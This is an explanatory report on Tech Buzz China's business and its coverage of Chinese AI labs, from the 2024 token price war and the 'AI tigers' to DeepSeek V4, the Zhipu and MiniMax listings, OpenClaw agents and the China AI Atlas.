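# Tech Buzz China's Reporting on Chinese AI Labs and Startups

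## The publication and the companies it covers, to the end of 2024

Tech Buzz China is an English-language podcast and newsletter about Chinese technology companies. Rui Ma, an analyst and startup investor who has split her career between the United States and China, founded it in 2018. According to her biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, it aims to educate and advise investors, funds and entrepreneurs about Chinese companies' products and strategies. Ma spent a decade in private equity and mergers at firms including Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, and was also a partner at the startup fund 500 Startups. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Tech Buzz China has also come to cover the Chinese companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

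### From podcast to paid newsletter

Rui Ma and Ying Lu hosted the podcast, which came out every two weeks, according to Podnews' *Tech Buzz China by Pandaily*. Ma said in Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Rui Ma, Co-Host, Tech Buzz China* that the two scripted their episodes and that she chose topics by scanning headlines several times a day for whatever seemed most important globally. The show was about the consumer internet. The early episodes on the site of its publisher, Pandaily, deal with telemedicine, online groceries, the video site Bilibili, and ByteDance's move into games and education.

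In an undated announcement, Tech Buzz China relaunched the paid edition of its newsletter, Tech Buzz China Insider, on Substack. Subscribers paid $25 a month or $250 a year for two long articles a month. Ed Sander, a Dutch writer on Chinese digital technology, and Freya Zhang, who had worked at Beijing startups for seven years, became the main writers. Rui Ma stepped back to spend more time on startup investing but stayed on as consulting editor, helping to pick topics and doing the final edit.

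More recently, Tech Buzz China has offered on its home page free articles every other week and paid articles of 6,000 to 10,000 words in the weeks between, each with a long free preview. In April 2026, the team told readers that it was slowly moving towards a weekly schedule because the news was coming too fast.

The audience is small and probably professional. In June 2026, Reletter's directory page *Tech Buzz China Insider* listed the newsletter as having "hundreds of paid subscribers" and 205 issues. Motherbase reproduces a Substack description that lists "thousands of subscribers", presumably including free ones. Fewer than a thousand paying readers would bring in at most about $300,000 a year at the relaunch price, so the other things Tech Buzz China sells may matter a good deal to its income.

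### Expert interviews, translations and trips

The relaunched newsletter was based on interviews from Six Degrees Intelligence, an expert network that connects paying clients with industry insiders. Each article was to draw on several such interviews and on Chinese-language technology media. The first subjects were again consumer platforms. Sander's own site, ChinaTalk, lists a piece on the shopping business of Douyin (the Chinese TikTok) among the free samples. Such interviews can turn up facts that no newspaper has, but readers have no transcripts to check them against.

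In April 2026, Rui Ma announced that the newsletter would occasionally run translated work from Weijin Research, a Shanghai firm that covers technology and energy for Chinese readers, which she valued because it was "China-centric". She wrote in a note at the head of *The Taobao Inside Qwen* (Tech Buzz China, 2026), an article on Alibaba's model family, that AI and translation tools were improving so quickly that there was "less and less reason to offer watered-down versions" of what people in China were already writing.

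The same note discloses that Tech Buzz China helps to run Weijin's Substack and X accounts, and that Weijin's founder, Zhou Jiangong, became chief executive of the Yicai Media Group after Alibaba had invested 1.2 billion yuan in Yicai. The collaboration's first article was therefore about a company that had invested in the former employer of Weijin's founder. This connection is relevant to the article's favorable assessment of Alibaba's position, though it is not evidence of bias.

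Tech Buzz China also sells research reports to executives and investors, and it runs tours of China for investors and founders, advertised on its home page as giving "direct access to AI labs". It now offers a version of the tours for children aged 10 to 18. The tours began during the podcast years. According to show notes on the feed of The China Project, a China news outlet, the first investor trip visited "a host of companies we've previously covered on the podcast".

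Lab visits help the journalism because visitors can ask engineers questions that press releases never answer. But the organiser needs the lab to host another visit next season, and a harsh article could lead the lab to refuse. Rui Ma's investing raises a similar worry. She backs young companies with links to Chinese technology through the TBC Syndicate, and the relaunch announcement promised subscribers the first look at any chance to invest alongside her.

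Tech Buzz China labels partner articles on its home page as work it did not produce. Neither the home page nor the relaunch announcement includes a rule on covering companies that host its tours or buy its reports, or addresses the concern about a conflict of interest. None of the articles discussed here shows a company getting gentler treatment in return for access, so the conflict remains only a possibility.

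### Tokens, APIs and open weights

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Developers charge by the million tokens, usually more for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends. The Chinese government now treats the token as an economic unit. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the head of the National Data Administration introduced an official Chinese word for it, *ciyuan*, and his agency put the country's use at 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, a 1,400-fold increase in a little over two years.

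Most business customers reach a model through an API, a paid connection that lets their own software send it requests. For example, a shop's customer-service program sends a buyer's question to the model and shows the buyer the answer. The shop pays for the tokens used. Switching to another supplier can be as easy as changing an address and a password, so a supplier can lose customers as soon as a rival cuts its prices.

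Some developers also release their models with open weights. Anyone can download these weights, which are the numbers set during training, run the model on their own machines and usually modify it. The developer gains users and a reputation but gives up control over how the model is sold. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, points out that foreign platforms take the profits when they host Chinese open-weight models.

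### Why no Chinese lab built ChatGPT first

Rui Ma's earliest recorded view of the AI labs comes from *The Evolution of Tech Giants in China 2023 with Rui Ma*, an Analyse Asia podcast interview released on 30 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT. She had asked several people with ties to top Chinese labs why they had not built ChatGPT themselves. The "universal answer", she said, was that OpenAI "probably had no idea what was going to happen" either. Generative AI had needed a lot of investment before anyone could tell what would come of it, which in her view made it a fundamentally different kind of technology.

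People explaining why a competitor beat them have an obvious reason to credit luck, and Rui Ma was passing on their answer second-hand. The part about investment has better support. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, gave a rare interview in July 2024 to a sub-brand of the Chinese outlet 36Kr. It appeared in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* (ChinaTalk is an American newsletter, not Sander's site). Liang argued that after thirty years of profiting from inventions made elsewhere, Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. Grace Shao, who writes the newsletter AI Proem, said in Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About* that startups in China have to prove a concept before anyone will fund it. A lab in that position could hardly have spent as much as OpenAI did on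 an unproven idea.

Zhipu, a startup from Tsinghua University, released its own pre-trained language model in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, so not everyone in China had ignored the technology. The labs' answer is therefore a better explanation for why nobody in China bet big on a chatbot than for a lack of know-how.

### The "AI tigers"

ChatGPT set off a rush that Chinese media called the "battle of a hundred models". The press called a small group of the startups that emerged from it "tigers", though the number kept changing. In early 2024, South China Morning Post's *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'* listed Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That December, ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, counted five, adding 01.AI. A month later, Liu (2025), in the Caixin Weekly cover story *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, added StepFun as the sixth. Osawa, in *DeepSeek's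 Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, called the same companies the "six little dragons". None of these reports names a person who coined the term. Liu credits "the market", and a more specific origin probably can't be found.

| Company | Founded | Founder or origin | Business at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2019 | Tsinghua University researchers | Models for businesses, and a chatbot |
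| MiniMax | 2021 | Yan Junjie, formerly of SenseTime | Companion apps such as Talkie, and a productivity app |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou | Models for health care, education and finance |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Kimi, a chatbot known for reading long documents |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft | Productivity and content tools, and work with phone makers |
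| 01.AI | 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee, investor | Low-cost models and business applications |

DeepSeek is missing from the list, though by the time of Liu's article it had released a model that it claimed came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was probably left out because it had no outside investors to value it. The tigers were "unicorns", private companies that investors valued at more than $1 billion, and the South China Morning Post called them investor favourites in its headline. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid for everything at DeepSeek, and in ChinaTalk's translation Liang says that he had no plans to raise capital in the short term. People closer to the technology did group DeepSeek with the tigers, as Liang's interviewer did in counting the seven companies as China's large-model startups.

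The tigers' money came largely from companies that were building rival models. In October 2023 Baichuan announced that it had raised $300 million from backers including Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. MERICS found that Alibaba alone had put billions of dollars into at least five of the leading startups while developing Qwen. According to Shao, nobody knew whether the technology would make money, so only the big internet companies, which had cash and understood it, were willing to back it. Alibaba and Tencent also rent out computing power, which startups need in large amounts to train models, so a stake could bring in a large cloud customer. Alibaba's stakes in five rivals were also a hedge, since it would lose less if one of them built a better model. These last two motives are inferred from the companies' positions; the companies did not announce them.

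It is hard to tell whether Tech Buzz China adopted the label. The free portions of two articles from April 2026 do not use it. The Qwen article groups companies by parent firm, and *The Hundred Shrimp War* (Tech Buzz China, 2026), an article on AI agents, calls Zhipu and MiniMax, by then both listed in Hong Kong, "pure-play AI model companies". This term is more useful to an investor because it describes what a shareholder would own. The China AI Atlas, the free database that Tech Buzz China launched in May 2026, covers ten labs, so it does not follow the list of six either.

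### The price war of May 2024

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model with 236 billion parameters. According to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, a translation of a 36Kr article, DeepSeek-V2's API cost 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for its Wenxin 4.0 model.

Two design choices made the price possible. A model refers back to all earlier tokens when it writes a new one, and the standard design keeps a large record of each in the chip's memory, which limits how many customers one server can handle at a time. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention keeps a compressed record that takes up 5 to 13% of the space. DeepSeek also used a "mixture of experts", in which the model consists of many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so most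 of its 236 billion parameters are not used for any given token.

DeepSeek also had its parent's hardware, including about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang said the price left a small profit and involved no subsidy. The 36Kr article gives a gross margin above 70%, but that assumes servers running at peak use, so Liang's account is safer to rely on.

The rivals followed within days. On 11 May Zhipu cut the price of its GLM-3-Turbo model from 5 yuan per million tokens to 1. Liang regarded ByteDance as the first real follower, because Zhipu's cut was to an entry-level product and its better models stayed expensive. ByteDance priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan on 15 May. Le reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market* that Alibaba cut the prices of nine Qwen models by up to 97% on 21 May. Qwen-Long went from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu responded about four hours later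 by making two of its lighter models free, and Tencent cut its prices too.

Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, treated the price cuts as the usual tactic of China's biggest companies. Liang took a similar view. He said that the large firms had far higher costs than his and that he had not expected anyone to match his prices at a loss, which he saw as the old internet habit of burning money on subsidies. 36Kr argued that a big company could still benefit, because the model was only a "storefront" for its cloud services. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can lose money on tokens and earn it back on cloud services. But in June Caixin (2024) reported that AI models had contributed very little to Baidu's 12% growth in cloud revenue.

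A startup with no cloud business had no other way to earn back the money it lost by cutting prices. On the day of Alibaba's cut, Kai-Fu Lee said 01.AI would stay out of the price war and keep its newest model, Yi-Large, at 20 yuan per million tokens. That was forty times the new price of Qwen-Long, though Yi-Large was 01.AI's top model and buyers would not have considered the two equivalent. DeepSeek's open weights added to the pressure, because any company with enough servers could now offer its model.

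The damage was probably uneven, since MiniMax earned most of its money from advertising and app subscriptions and had less to lose from cheap tokens than a company that sold them. In July Liang predicted that "two or three" of the six might survive, since all were still burning money. At the end of the year all six were still in business, and Liu said they had steadied themselves for the time being.

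Tech Buzz China is not known to have commented on the price war in 2024 or soon after. This may only reflect its choice of subjects. Its newsletter's standing description listed the internet, e-commerce and electric vehicles, but not AI.

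## DeepSeek, consumer apps, stock listings and agents, January 2025 to April 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek, the lab that had started the price war, released R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and programming. The release triggered a sell-off in US technology shares, according to The Star's *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026). By late February Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, was reporting 100 million downloads.

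According to Caixin's *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025), competition in China had shifted by March from signing up consumers to improving the technology. Within a year it shifted back to signing up consumers. Caixin (2026) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 4.5 billion yuan on subsidies for their AI apps for the 2026 Lunar New Year.

DeepSeek's model had moved the American stock market, but the company earned little from its fame. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* blames Liang Wenfeng's decision to keep his team on research instead of building a mass-market product like Sam Altman's ChatGPT, and argues that he also lost staff and his lead over Chinese rivals as a result. The Information reported that DeepSeek's revenue had reached $70 million as of July 2026, ten times the figure for 2025, which implies about $7 million for 2025. Liang may not have minded, since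 he had a hedge fund to cover expenses.

### Rui Ma at the Shanghai conference

R1 also made foreigners more curious about Chinese AI, and Tech Buzz China already led tours for them. In late July 2025, Rui Ma took a group of founders and investors from Silicon Valley, Europe and India to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The group also met with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, leading venture capital firms, and startups less than a year old, according to *What Silicon Valley Learned in Shanghai*, a podcast interview with Ma (Jiang, 2025).

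She gave several more interviews about what she had seen, including Into Asia's *Inside China's AI Boom*, and discussed it in August on an Asia Society panel, *China's Tech Front* (2025). Her ties to the industry went beyond investing and running tours. The Asia Society introduced her as chief operating officer of AlphaWatch.AI, an AI company, and Grace Shao's introduction to AI Proem's *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era* mentioned that she had advised AI companies in recent years.

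Even so, one theme she brought back was bad news for the labs. A chapter of the AI Proem interview is headed "Willingness to pay for LLMs isn't there", referring to large language models. Fortune (2026) described the same problem a year later. Chinese companies routinely build software that an American company would buy, and China's software market is worth roughly $60 billion, about a quarter of the $237 billion American market. Labs that sell models to Chinese businesses therefore have customers who are used to paying little or nothing.

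Another theme, from Jiang's interview, was that people in Chinese AI consider energy a solved problem. This looks too optimistic. Fortune reported that some provinces halve electricity costs for certain computing facilities, but also that data centers are straining regional grids.

Robots also got a lot of attention. In summer 2026, *WAIC 2026* (Tech Buzz China and Ma, 2026) looked back at the previous year's fair. Just over 80 companies exhibited robots or related technology in 2025, and human operators walked the halls with their machines. A humanoid that crossed a crowded room without falling over counted as progress. By 2026 there were more than 200 such exhibitors, and visitors wanted to know whether the robots could do useful work. Tech Buzz China thought the industry had not yet answered that question.

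### Why Chinese AI apps earned so little

Three months after the conference, Tech Buzz China and Unique Research, a Chinese firm, quantified the reluctance to pay. They ranked the world's top 100 AI apps from private companies by annual recurring revenue, the amount subscriptions and similar contracts would bring in over a year at the current rate. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) reported that only four of the companies were Chinese as of August 2025: Glority, Plaud, ByteDance and Zuoyebang. Together they accounted for about $447 million, or 1.23%, of the $36.4 billion total.

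OpenAI and Anthropic distort that percentage because they accounted for about $24 billion together. Without them, the Chinese share rises only to about 3.6%. The highest-ranked Chinese company was Glority, whose best-known product identifies plants from photographs, in 20th place with $173 million. DeepSeek and the six AI tigers were not in the ranking.

Rui Ma blamed the way Chinese startups raise and earn money. She said they went after quick revenue from sources such as public-sector projects because winning customers worldwide takes more capital, which was harder to raise in China than in the United States. She said many Chinese investors "don't even consider investing in AI software startups any more" and had moved on to fields like robotics. Of the 23 top-earning Chinese AI apps, 19 made most of their money abroad. Some companies had gone abroad altogether, including HeyGen, which makes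 AI video, and Manus, which makes agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps).

The ranking left out apps from listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it counted Plaud as Chinese although Plaud is registered in the United States. Unique Research estimated revenue partly by tracking how many visitors go from an app's website to a payment service such as Stripe. Chinese customers tend to pay through Alipay or WeChat, often without leaving the app, so this method probably captures foreign sales more reliably than domestic ones. That may explain some of the gap between domestic and overseas revenue, but it could hardly explain a gap as wide as the one between Chinese and American companies.

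### Distribution against technology

If few people in China would pay for a chatbot, the companies best placed to offer one were those that already had an audience and could afford to give it away. Counterpoint Research's *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China* took this view of Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's owner, and concluded that having the best distribution matters more than having the best technology.

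Alibaba's experience supports this. Developers around the world used its open-weight Qwen models, but its chatbot app, then called Tongyi, had only 3.1 million monthly users in September 2025 and ranked tenth in China, according to Caixin (2025). Alibaba relaunched the app under the Qwen name in November. By December it ranked fifth, according to QuestMobile figures in KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025).

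DeepSeek is a counterexample in the same ranking. Doubao came first with 155 million weekly users, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek, which had roughly 80 million. But DeepSeek was ahead of apps from Tencent and Alibaba, even though it had no social network or shopping site and, if ChinaTalk is right, little interest in consumers. Publicity from R1 brought it users, as a large platform does for Doubao. Few labs can count on the kind of publicity that R1 got from causing a stock market sell-off, so Counterpoint's rule is probably still the better guide for other labs.

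### Ordering milk tea through Qwen

Alibaba then tried a different way of using its distribution. On 15 January 2026 it connected the Qwen app to its other services, including the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay, the travel agency Fliggy and the map service Amap. Users could buy something by asking for it in a sentence. Tech Buzz China built its April article on Qwen around this feature.

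In the article's first example, a user in Beijing told Qwen they wanted coffee, and Qwen listed nearby cafés by rating and delivery time. When the user asked for an iced coconut latte with no extra sugar, Qwen found a shop that sold one and offered one-click checkout. Another user wanted a two-day trip to Beijing for 1,000 yuan. Qwen split the request into parts, got routes from Amap and hotel prices from Fliggy, checked ticket prices, and put everything on a web page with a map, a budget and booking buttons. In both cases, Qwen turned a vague request into precise ones that Alibaba's services could already fill. A rival with an equally good model would still need the shops, couriers and payment system.

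Alibaba promoted the feature over the Lunar New Year holiday, when its competitors were also spending heavily. The table's spending figure for ByteDance comes from Caixin, and the rest come from Tech Buzz China.

| Company and app | Holiday spending | Peak daily users | What the campaign promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 billion yuan | 73.5 million | Buying things by asking for them |
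| ByteDance, Doubao | 1 billion yuan, for an exclusive partnership with the televised Spring Festival Gala | 145 million | Making profile pictures and greetings |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 40.5 million | Sharing cash gifts with friends |

Fortune reported that Doubao had 100 million daily users over the holiday. That figure may be an average, while Tech Buzz China reported a peak. Doubao was well ahead of Qwen on either figure.

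Tech Buzz China argued that Alibaba nevertheless had the clearest way to make money, because it gets paid when an order goes through. ByteDance must make money from users' attention by selling ads or steering them to Douyin's shops. Tencent's users buy through many separate mini-programs, the small apps inside WeChat.

This is true, but many of those orders would have gone through anyway. Someone who asks Qwen for a milk tea that they would otherwise have ordered on Taobao brings Alibaba no new revenue, and the article's count included all transactions, not just additional ones. The stronger argument for Alibaba is that if people start shopping through chatbots, it would much rather they used its own than ByteDance's.

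Over the holiday, users made more than 200 million purchases this way, including 10 million orders for milk tea in nine hours. Alibaba's 3 billion yuan was therefore at most 15 yuan, or about $2, per purchase. Tech Buzz China compared the campaign with ordinary marketing, which costs e-commerce companies around $100 for each new customer. At that rate, Alibaba would have gained about 4.2 million customers for $415 million, Tech Buzz China's conversion of the 3 billion yuan. That is fewer than 6% of the people who used Qwen on its busiest day, so Alibaba did well if one in fifteen kept ordering through Qwen. The comparison makes the campaign look somewhat better than it was, because most of these people probably had Taobao accounts already and Alibaba was paying to change their habits.

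The evidence that the habits changed is weak. Tech Buzz China quoted Pan Helin, an expert adviser to China's industry ministry, as saying that "the real test comes after the incentives fade". Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a user who got his free milk tea and never opened the app again. He is only one person, but the holiday figures don't show how many others did the same, since free tea would have produced a record whether or not people kept using the app.

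### Zhipu and MiniMax go public

Stand-alone labs could not afford giveaways on this scale, and two of them turned to the stock market. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about $560 million. MiniMax listed the next day and raised about $620 million. Tech Buzz China called them the first companies anywhere to go public with AI models as their main business, well ahead of OpenAI.

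Both companies' losses far exceeded their revenue. Zhipu's prospectus showed revenue of about 190 million yuan for the first half of 2025 and a loss of about 2.4 billion yuan. MiniMax's showed revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 and a loss of about $510 million, though well over half of that loss was a non-cash charge from the rising value of its preference shares.

Zhipu and MiniMax have little in common beyond building models. Zhipu sells mainly to Chinese businesses, so it is more exposed to their reluctance to pay for software. MiniMax sells apps and video tools to consumers. It can find customers anywhere in the world, but it has to keep winning them back from free products.

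Zhipu's shares soon rose 80% and MiniMax's rose more, according to The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*. The article also quoted an analyst on the high cost of computing under US chip sanctions. By April, Tech Buzz China put the value of each company at about $40 billion and attributed much of the rise to a piece of free software.

### OpenClaw and the price of an agent

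OpenClaw turns a language model into an agent that can read files, control a browser, send messages and keep working unattended. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built it as a side project in late 2025. It is free and works with almost any model. Nearly a thousand people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it, and some vendors charged 1,000 yuan for a home visit. Tencent also launched ClawBot, which Fortune described as a WeChat contact through which users can give OpenClaw tasks.

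Tech Buzz China wrote that an OpenClaw agent uses 10 to 50 times as much computing power as a chat session, and gave two reasons. The agent checks in every 30 minutes, even when its owner has asked for nothing new. It also chains tasks together. At each step, the model has to process the record of the earlier steps. If a task takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000. A short question to a chatbot might take 1,000. Developers can store work the model has already done on earlier text, so the computing power needed rises more slowly than the token count, but it still rises a lot.

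Tech Buzz China concluded from this that the money would go to "whoever sells the compute and the tokens", because OpenClaw is free and the many Chinese products derived from it were quickly becoming free as well. It had some evidence for the part about compute. The rental price of Nvidia's H200 chips had risen 25 to 30% in a month, and buyers faced delivery times stretching to mid-2027.

The token half is harder to defend. Tech Buzz China itself stressed that OpenClaw users can change models as easily as they change mobile carriers. That ought to push prices down, as it did in the 2024 price war. Token sellers can avoid this only if their model is clearly better or everyone is short of chips.

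### Zhipu's first quarter

Tech Buzz China (2026) reported in *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* that calls to Zhipu's API rose 400% in the first quarter of 2026 while the API price rose by about 83%. Zhipu's subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, had 242,000 paying users at the end of 2025. In February, Zhipu raised the plan's price for new subscribers by roughly 30% and dropped the first-purchase discount, and in April it raised international prices again.

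A 400% increase means five times as many calls, which at 1.83 times the price gives about nine times the revenue. This holds only if the new price applied for the whole period and the average call stayed the same length, and neither is certain. Some customers probably paid the old price for part of the quarter, which would lower the result, while agents tend to make longer calls, which would raise it.

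By the end of March, Zhipu reported annualized revenue of about $250 million from its API and developer platform. Dividing that by nine suggests the business brought in only about $27 million a year before the surge. The growth is impressive but started from a low base, and the annualized figure will hold only if Zhipu can repeat a very good month for a full year. Its market value of $40 billion was 160 times the annualized figure, although Zhipu has other revenue too.

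None of these numbers includes costs. Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan ($220 million) on research and development in the first half of 2025, before the agent boom. Half a year of API revenue at the March rate would be $125 million, which would not cover that spending even if answering requests were free. Answering requests is expensive, and more so when chip rents are rising.

Tech Buzz China took higher prices and higher use together as a sign of resilient demand, which seems right, but Zhipu may also have been running out of chips. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* mentions reports that Zhipu was restricting use because of a computing shortage. A company that short of computing raises prices partly to ration what it has, and it can't grow much further until it finds more hardware. The shortage let Zhipu charge more for tokens but also made its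 own supplies more expensive. Alibaba was better protected because it designs chips and runs China's largest cloud business as well as training models.

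## The China AI Atlas and the argument against model rankings, April to July 2026

The chip shortage that helped Zhipu raise its prices also shaped Tech Buzz China's view of DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek previewed the model on 24 April 2026, and its larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell about 9% that day, while Hong Kong's Hang Seng index rose slightly. Investors apparently expected DeepSeek to take business from the two listed labs. Tech Buzz China disagreed, and when it launched the China AI Atlas a month later, it used the episode to argue that a model's rank is a poor guide to its developer's business.

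### What V4 did for DeepSeek's rivals

V4 came fourteenth on Code Arena, a ranking of models' programming ability, behind models from Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In *Forget the Leaderboard*, Tech Buzz China (2026) gave more weight to the fact that V4 ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so all Chinese labs are short of computing power. Tech Buzz China argued that V4 helped all of them, because if Huawei's chips can serve a model this large, every lab has another possible supplier.

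The post cited J.P. Morgan, whose analysts had called the sell-off an overreaction two days after it happened. According to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek 'Shocks' Knowledge Atlas and MINIMAX-W* (2026), they thought Zhipu and MiniMax had more demand than they could serve, so more chips would let them turn requests into revenue. They added that DeepSeek had published V4's efficiency techniques and rivals had needed only four to six months to adopt an earlier one. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) was similarly unimpressed by the model and positive about its use of Chinese chips.

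This argument depends on how many chips Huawei can make. V4 showed that Ascend chips work for a model of this size, but Zhipu benefits only if it can buy them, and DeepSeek wants them too.

Another of J.P. Morgan's arguments became outdated almost immediately. At launch, V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 cost $3.50, so the analysts argued that DeepSeek was not sharply undercutting its rivals. DeepSeek then discounted V4 Pro by 75%, which left Zhipu charging four times as much. On 27 April, Zhipu's shares fell another 3.4% and MiniMax's another 10%, according to Invezz's *DeepSeek price slash fuels competition, hits Zhipu, Minimax* (2026).

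### The price cut

DeepSeek announced on 23 May that its 75% discount on V4 Pro would be permanent. Tech Buzz China reported that the price would drop to $0.35 per million input tokens on 1 June, but the $0.35 figure is probably a mistake. The launch price was $1.74, and a quarter of that is $0.435, which the Atlas's own DeepSeek page listed on the day of the post. Customers also saw no new drop on 1 June. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* explained that the cut replaced a promotion due to end on 31 May.

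Tech Buzz China thought DeepSeek was using the price to show that Chinese chips and storage work at scale. That is possible, since DeepSeek had said at launch that V4 Pro would get cheaper as Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 chips. But DeepSeek may simply have wanted more customers. It did not disclose whether chip supply was behind the cut, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026).

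The permanent price did not last. DeepSeek's later price list, *Models & Pricing*, gives prices for an August version of V4 Pro. Input costs $0.66 per million tokens off-peak and $1.32 at peak times, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday. Output at peak times costs $3.96, more than at launch. A company with plenty of chips would have little reason to charge double during the working day, so V4 had probably not ended the shortage, even for DeepSeek.

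### Ten labs and five questions

The Atlas covers ten active labs. Five belong to larger companies: Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed (which makes Doubao), Tencent's Hunyuan, Xiaomi's MiMo and Meituan's LongCat. The other five are the stand-alone labs DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and StepFun. Tech Buzz China also keeps entries for Baichuan and 01.AI, two of the former "AI tigers", which no longer compete to build the most advanced general models.

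Tech Buzz China asks five questions about these labs: how they reach users (distribution), how they make money (commercialization), where they get computing power, who works for them (talent), and what parent platform they have, if any. None of the questions covers model safety, such as how a lab tests its models for dangerous behavior.

Each lab also gets a short label for how it operates. The table shows six of them with the Atlas's figures from late May and June 2026.

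| Lab | Label | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Cost-Curve Rebels | $50 billion, rumored, from talks on its first outside funding | Not disclosed |
| Zhipu | Academic-to-Enterprise Pipeline | $64.9 billion on 9 June | About $105 million in 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Long Window | $20 billion, from its May funding round | Over $200 million annualized, April |
| MiniMax | Multimodal Showrunners | $18.7 billion on 9 June | $79 million in 2025 |
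| Qwen | Open-Model Bazaar | None, owned by Alibaba | About $1.3 billion, January to March, for all Alibaba's AI-related cloud products |
| Baichuan | Healthcare Hard Pivot | $2.8 billion, undated | Not disclosed |

Tech Buzz China warns that the revenue figures are not directly comparable. Its *Revenue & ARR* page puts Zhipu's market value at 130 to 216 times its annualized revenue, compared with about 20 times for Anthropic. The range for Zhipu is based on Tech Buzz China's own estimate that the company brings in $300 million to $500 million a year. Zhipu has disclosed only its API revenue, and its market value is about 260 times that figure.

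Tech Buzz China describes the Atlas on its *About* page as "an alpha research product, not a finished database". The description is fair, because the Atlas is inconsistent in places. The home page lists "10 major + 1 pivot", the lab directory gives a total of 11 labs and the revenue page gives 12. Liang Wenfeng's profile gives both 2015 and 2016 as the founding year of High-Flyer, his hedge fund.

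These slips are mostly harmless, but the valuations matter more to an investor. Moonshot's profile lists a valuation of $20 billion, while a news item from 8 June lower on the profile reports $30 billion. MiniMax was worth about $33.6 billion on 2 June, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), nearly twice the Atlas's figure for a week later. Its shares may have fallen, or one source may have left some shares out of its valuation.

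The Atlas dates Baichuan's move to healthcare to mid-2024. But Baichuan didn't close its team for financial clients until March 2025, as TechNode (2025) reported, and its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, announced the medical focus in an open letter that April. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) presented the change as a way to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed. If the move began in mid-2024, DeepSeek's R1 could have sped it up but not caused it. A rival's release pushed Baichuan out of the main race if Bloomberg Law is right, which counts against the idea that such releases help everyone. Baichuan now works on medical models, including an AI paediatrician developed with Beijing Children's Hospital.

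### Owning distribution or renting it

Tech Buzz China sees distribution as the clearest way to divide the ten labs. The five with parent companies can put their models into apps that hundreds of millions of people already open every day. A stand-alone lab has to build an audience from nothing, win business customers one at a time, or sell through another company's cloud and give up part of the margin.

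Its main example is Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video model, which accounts for over 80% of the computing used each day for AI video in China. Kuaishou's Kling has about 14% and Alibaba's Wanxiang about 4%. People use Seedance inside CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, and then publish on Douyin.

The example is weaker than it looks. Kuaishou also owns a large video app through which it can distribute Kling, yet Kling trails far behind Seedance. Some of Seedance's lead must therefore come from ByteDance's greater size or the quality of the model. Share of computing also doesn't measure share of users or revenue, because a model that needs more computing per video will have a higher share.

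Owning an app also does little to help a company's agent work inside other companies' apps. WeChat, Taobao and Alipay all restricted ByteDance's Doubao agent when it tried to act in them. Tech Buzz China saw this as a limit on any lab without an operating system or a super-app.

The stand-alone labs have found different ways around the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at the sales and marketing jobs the labs advertised. At Zhipu, most were in sales to businesses, while at MiniMax and Moonshot, most were in marketing. About 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumers. The stand-alone labs also have ties to the platforms. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese company filings, found that Tencent has invested in all five labs and Alibaba in three.

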